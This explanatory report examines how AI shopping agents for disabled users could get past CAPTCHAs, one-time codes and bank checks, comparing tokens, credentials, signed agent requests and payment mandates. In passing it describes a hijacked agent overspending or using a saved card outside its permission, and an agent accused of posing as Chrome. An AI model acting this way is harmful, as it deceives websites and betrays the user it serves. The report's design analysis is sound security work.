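The agent asks about the oat milk, she picks soya, and the order comes to $78.40. The agent places it and sends her an accessible receipt with the changes, the total and the cancellation deadline. She has answered one question from the agent instead of three. The shop's puzzle and code and the bank's approval may still interrupt her, because the agent's developer can't remove them.

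If someone hijacks the agent, she can lose at most $80 on groceries in any seven days, or $320 before the 28-day permission expires. This assumes the payment provider counts a rolling week. If the allowance reset every Monday, an attacker could spend $80 late on Sunday and another $80 just after midnight, and a 28-day permission that began on a Wednesday would include five allowances, worth $400. She would probably stop the purchases after the first strange delivery. Everything goes to her home, so the attacker gets nothing, and the shop may take back some of the unwanted groceries.

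These figures hold only if every purchase goes through the permission. If her shop account has a saved card and the agent is signed in, a hijacked agent could ignore the permission and pay with the card. To prevent this, the shop would have to apply the limit to all the agent's orders, or she would have to remove the card.

The $80 also doesn't limit what the agent can reveal. The agent could leak her address, her past orders or, if it can open her email, far more. Parker describes a design in which Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to its task, so an agent buying groceries couldn't read her inbox. Google started with a simpler version that doesn't separate the sites an agent may read from those it may also act on.

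## Designs that let a website recognise a person or an authorised agent

A standing permission removes two of the agent's own stops from the $78.40 grocery order. The shop's puzzle, its one-time code and the bank's approval remain. Before accepting an order, a shop or bank may want to establish three separate facts:

- **A person is behind the request.** Someone wants these groceries, and the visitor isn't a program trying out stolen passwords.
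- **Which agent is acting.** The visitor is OpenAI's browser agent, say, and not a program imitating it.
- **The account holder authorised this act.** The woman whose card will pay agreed to this purchase.

A person may be present, or an agent may be genuine, without the customer having authorised the purchase. A thief with her password is a real person and may be using a genuine agent from a reputable company. A puzzle tests only whether a person is present, and software now solves enough puzzles that passing one is weak evidence of that. A one-time code shows that the visitor can read the customer's messages, but not that she agreed to spend $78.40.

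Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, points out that websites now have to check separately whether a visitor is a person and whether an agent is allowed, which they never had to do before. Le Hegaret cites Cloudflare figures showing that in 2026, for the first time, people's own browsing made up less than half of the traffic to sites on its network. Agents' daily requests grew by more than 1,700% in the year to September.

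### Accessibility cookies

hCaptcha, a company that supplies puzzles to other websites, lets people who can't solve them register for a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the browser. hCaptcha describes the process:

1. The user registers an email address on hCaptcha's accessibility page.
2. She opens a link in an email, which puts an encrypted cookie in her browser.
3. When she meets an hCaptcha puzzle on another site, hCaptcha reads the cookie. It then lets her through or asks her a question in text, depending partly on the site's settings.
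4. The cookie works several times a day. She has to log in periodically to renew it, and separately on each device.

In an example from hCaptcha (2021), the question is what object can give the time, and the answer is "clock". Any current language model could answer that, so the protection comes mainly from the daily limit and from hCaptcha's checks for fraudulent email addresses and odd patterns of use.

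One advantage is that she doesn't have to send anyone a medical certificate. But hCaptcha can read its cookie on a shop's page only if her browser allows cross-site cookies. Some browsers block these because advertisers use them to track people around the web. AppleVis' *CAPTCHA*, a guide for blind users of Apple products, explains how to change the setting in Safari. A blind visitor may therefore have to give up a privacy protection that sighted visitors keep. Dalton (2021), writing on WebAIM's email list, objected to having to store a cookie that other users don't need. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) calls the cookie a great idea that doesn't work in practice.

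If the customer's agent runs in her own browser, the cookie is there for the agent too. A cloud browser would need its own.

### Anonymous tokens

Privacy Pass, a system from 2018, lets a browser prove that its user has passed a check somewhere else without revealing who she is. Its inventors wanted to spare people who use Tor, a browser that hides their location, from solving Cloudflare's puzzles again and again. It works in four steps:

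1. The browser picks a long random number and disguises it.
2. The user passes a check, and a company called the issuer signs the disguised number.
3. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen.
4. The browser later gives the number and signature to a website, which checks that the signature is genuine and that nobody has already used the number.

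In the version based on RSA, a common signature method, the browser disguises its number *m* by multiplying it by *r*^*e*, where *r* is random and *e* is part of the issuer's public key. (This description leaves out some padding.) The issuer raises the result to its secret power *d*, which gives *m*^*d* × *r*. The browser divides by *r* to get the signature, *m*^*d*. The issuer never learns *r*, so it can't match the finished token to the user who asked for it.

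The original design used a CAPTCHA as the check. A blind customer who couldn't solve it got no tokens to skip later CAPTCHAs. W3C hoped issuers would fix this by accepting other kinds of check.

#### Apple's device tokens

Apple built Private Access Tokens into iOS 16 and macOS 13 in 2022. According to Educated Guesswork, Apple checks that the device is genuine Apple hardware and that the owner's iCloud account is in good standing, and can also limit how many tokens each device gets. Cloudflare's *Private Access Tokens* says that Cloudflare requests the tokens automatically, and hCaptcha's *Announcing Support for Private Access Tokens* (2022) says that hCaptcha does too. Google Cloud's *Understand how Fraud Defense uses Private Access Tokens* explains that Google treats a token as one signal among several, so users with tokens see fewer puzzles but may still get some.

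For a blind person with a recent iPhone, this is close to ideal, because she doesn't have to see, hear or type anything and the shop learns nothing about her disability. But it doesn't help a blind person who uses the free screen reader NVDA on a Windows computer. The token also shows only that a real device is present, so someone with a room full of iPhones can pass the check too.

Mozilla (2026) objects that such tokens give the manufacturer power over which software people may use on the web. Disabled people have particular reason to worry, because small developers make some of the tools they depend on. Google's Web Environment Integrity, which it abandoned in 2023, would have gone further by verifying the browser as well as the device.

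#### Tokens from any trusted site

Mozilla prefers a design called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it began outlining with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others in May 2026. In June, Cloudflare announced that Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify were working on it with Cloudflare. According to Manic, PACT wasn't in service at the end of July, and Mozilla says much of the detail still needs work.

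PACT depends on the idea that a shop doesn't need to know who a visitor is if it can limit how much each visitor does. It would work like this:

1. A site where the customer has something that is hard to fake in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, gives her browser some anonymous tokens. Mozilla calls this site an Anchor.
2. When she visits a shop, her browser exchanges a token for a credential. The shop learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one.
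3. The credential contains a hidden counter. On each visit, the shop learns only whether she is within its limit. It can raise her allowance if she behaves well and lower it if she doesn't.

An agent could carry its user's credentials, which would leave the user accountable for what it did. Alternatively, the developer could act as an Anchor and vouch for its agents.

This could suit disabled people very well. A library of talking books knows that its members are real people, so it could be an Anchor, and the shop wouldn't find out that the customer had come from a library for the blind. (That holds only if the shop trusts several Anchors. If the library were the only one on its list, the secret would be out.)

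PACT also has two weaknesses that matter more to disabled people than to others. Someone with no suitable account anywhere would fall back on today's methods, including the CAPTCHA. The shop also lowers a visitor's allowance when it detects suspicious behaviour, which might include the evenly spaced key presses of a switch user. Several sites can share one credential, so a misjudgment on one could reduce that user's access to all of them.

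### Personhood credentials

A system that identifies customers by their devices can count one person with fifty phones as fifty customers. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials, then gives her one to keep on her phone. When a shop asks, the phone proves mathematically that she holds a valid credential, without revealing her name. It also gives the shop a pseudonym that is used nowhere else. The shop can recognise her when she returns, or ban her, but the shop and her bank can't use their pseudonyms to link their records about her.

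The proposal suggests that people could also use these credentials to vouch for AI agents acting for them. It treats equitable access as one of the main challenges. For disabled people, most of the trouble would come at enrolment. A blind American has no driving licence, the document most Americans would bring. She can get another identity card, but that may mean travelling to an office and filling in a form she can't read. Someone who rarely leaves her bed may not be able to make the trip.

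Using biometrics instead of the documents would create other obstacles. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues a similar credential after photographing a person's irises, which someone with two artificial eyes does not have. Fingerprints exclude people without fingers and some older people whose prints have worn down, according to W3C's note, which recommends offering a choice of unrelated biometrics. European and American accessibility rules for public purchasing already rule out relying on a single biometric.

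Having several issuers would help, because a person rejected by one could try another. It would also let each person collect several credentials, but that seems acceptable because a thief with five identities is far less dangerous than one with ten thousand. No large online shop appears to require a personhood credential yet.

### Signed requests from agents

None of these credentials tells a shop which agent is visiting. For that it needs a signature like the one OpenAI's agents attach to their requests. The format comes from a standard called HTTP Message Signatures. Web Bot Auth is an effort at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that sets technical standards for the internet, to have agents and other automated visitors use it in the same way. ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's earlier product, added three lines to each request, according to HUMAN Security:

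- **Signature-Agent** gives the address chatgpt.com, where the website can find OpenAI's public keys.
- **Signature-Input** lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, and can include an expiry time so that nobody can copy the request and reuse it next week.
- **Signature** contains the signature itself.

HUMAN checks these signatures for the websites it protects. By default it lets ChatGPT agent read pages, log in and buy things, but it advises site owners to require explicit approval for login and checkout. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature.

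Adoption of signatures is patchy. Le Hegaret reports that in June 2026 ChatGPT agent made up 7.0% of the agent traffic on HUMAN's network, while Perplexity's Comet made up 47.6%. Amazon has accused Comet of posing as Chrome. A shop therefore can't assume that a visitor without a signature is a person.

Small developers would struggle to benefit from signing requests. A volunteer who wrote a switch app for a friend could publish a key, but a shop that had never heard of him would have no reason to trust it. If an agent runs on the user's computer, anyone with a copy of the program could extract the developer's private key from it, so the developer would have to sign requests on its own servers or issue each copy a separate key that expires quickly.

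### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what the customer agreed to, like the limits in her standing permission. The first version of AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, defined three kinds:

- An **intent mandate** records what the customer wants and her limits, for purchases made while she is away.
- A **cart mandate** records her approval of a particular basket at an exact price.
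- A **payment mandate** tells the card network and her bank that an agent took part, and whether she was present.

Banks normally have to use the shop, the amount and the customer's history to judge a payment. With a mandate, the bank could also check that the order was within limits the customer had signed, and could consult those limits if she later disputed a charge.

The mandate's value depends on whether the user understood the limits she approved, and her signature is not evidence of that if she couldn't read them on the screen.

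More than 60 companies backed AP2 at its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Their backing shows industry interest, but not how many shops accept mandates. Walmart's spending limits would serve a similar purpose within a single shop.

### Exclusion, privacy and theft

| Design | Who may be left out | What it reveals about disability | Who controls admission | What happens if someone steals it or rents it out |
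|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility cookie | People whose browsers block it | hCaptcha learns that she asked for an accommodation | hCaptcha and the website | He gets a few passes a day |
| Apple's device token | People without a recent Apple device and an account | Nothing | Apple, and websites that accept the token | A stolen token works once, but a rented phone keeps getting more |
| PACT credential | People with no account that the website trusts | Nothing, if the website trusts several kinds of Anchor | The website, or a service it chooses | He uses up her allowance, and she may lose access |
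| Personhood credential | People without documents or a usable biometric | Nothing to the shop, but perhaps a lot to the issuer | The issuers, and websites that choose among them | He passes as one person, and websites may ban her for what he does |
| Signed agent request | Users of little-known agents | Nothing, unless the agent is made for disabled people | The website or its security company | Impostors can use a stolen key until the developer replaces it |
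| Payment mandate | People who can't use the approval screen | Her purchases may reveal a medical condition | The shop, the payment provider and the bank | He can spend up to her limits |

Renting is harder to prevent than theft because the owner cooperates. Someone short of money might let a criminal use her credential for $5 a month, and a carer might rent out a disabled woman's credential without telling her. Limits on use make renting less profitable. Suppose each credential allows 20 login attempts an hour. A thief who wants to try 10,000 stolen passwords within an hour would need 500 credentials, costing $2,500, while a customer ordering groceries would hardly notice the limit. Puzzles would deter the thief less, because he can pay someone to solve them for much less money, and they would obstruct a disabled customer far more than the limit would.

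### A status for assistive agents

Android exempts reviewed accessibility tools from its ban on autonomous apps, and the web could do something similar. An organisation would review agents made for disabled people and publish a list of the approved agents' keys. Websites would agree to admit any agent whose signature matched a key on the list. Once reviewed, the volunteer's switch app would get the same treatment as OpenAI's agent, and a shop could no longer justify blocking the app by saying it had mistaken it for a thief's program.

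A signature from an agent made for blind people would reveal to every shop that the customer is probably blind. Screen readers don't reveal this. W3C's note discusses a related proposal, in which only disabled people would register for a way around verification, and reports that disabled people usually oppose such schemes strongly because of the threat to privacy and the stigma. The note distinguishes these schemes from services where people choose to identify themselves, such as Bookshare, an American library that requires proof of a disability affecting reading. A customer whose agent revealed her disability to every shop would lose that choice.

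The list would also leave out general agents, which many disabled people use. Nobody could enforce it across the web as Google can across its app store, because each website decides for itself whom to admit. In practice, security companies such as Cloudflare and HUMAN would hold much of the power, since many sites rely on them to screen visitors.

#### Identification as a way to block

HUMAN lets its customers use a menu to grant or withdraw each of ChatGPT agent's permissions, so a shop that recognises the agent by its signature can block it from checking out in a few clicks. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Perplexity case left shops free to do this.

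Shops have their own reason not to abuse the signature. If they block agents that sign their requests but miss those that pose as Chrome, developers will learn not to sign, and the shops will know less about their visitors than before.

Anonymity would protect disabled users better. An agent could present a token showing it was on a list of reviewed agents, some general and some made for disabled people, without showing which one it was, so a shop couldn't single out the assistive ones. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes credentials for agents that would let sites limit their requests without identifying users. But IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft on the same idea, acknowledges that websites couldn't use it to allow, ban or audit particular agents. If one agent kept ordering the wrong things, the shop would have to rely on the reviewers to remove it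 from the list. A shop could also still refuse every agent, and only the law or a loss of customers could make it accept them.

A better basis for the list would be how an agent behaves, not who uses it. Yasskin and Capadisli (2026), in *User Agents*, a note from the W3C's architecture group, count AI systems that act on websites for people as user agents, alongside browsers. They hold that every user agent owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty. Reviewers could turn those duties into tests:

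- **Protection:** does the agent resist planted instructions?
- **Honesty:** does it report what it actually did?
- **Loyalty:** does it choose products for the user's benefit and not its developer's?

A general-purpose agent that passed could join the list, and nobody would have to reveal a disability to use it. But the note doesn't require websites to admit such agents, and Accessibility.build points out that the W3C's wider plans don't cover access through agents.

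### The last three stops in the grocery order

The blind customer's remaining stops belong to the shop and the bank, so they would have to make these changes.

| Stop | What could replace it | What she would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's puzzle | A PACT credential carried by her agent, or the agent's signature combined with a limit on login attempts | Nothing |
| The shop's one-time code | A link between her account and her agent, which she sets up with a passkey | Unlock her phone or computer once |
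| The bank's approval | A signed mandate for up to $80 a week at this shop | Approve it with the bank once every 28 days |

The agent's ordinary signature doesn't identify the customer, so the shop should give her agent a separate key when she links it to her account. The key should work only for that account, and she should be able to cancel it. The shop can still send a code when something changes, such as the delivery address.

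Banks already do something similar without AI. European rules allow a customer to add a shop to a list of trusted payees, and her bank may then skip its usual check when she pays that shop. A mandate would be safer, since it also has a spending limit and an end date. The bank should still be able to stop a payment that looks like fraud.

Over four weekly orders, the original process could interrupt her 24 times. With every replacement in place, she would be interrupted three times at the start, to approve the standing permission, link the agent and approve the mandate. If the shop ran out of something each week, she would also answer a question about substitutions each week, making seven interruptions. If her bank also wouldn't accept the mandate and kept asking about each payment, there would be ten, and she would need a banking app that works with her screen reader to answer the four about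 payments.
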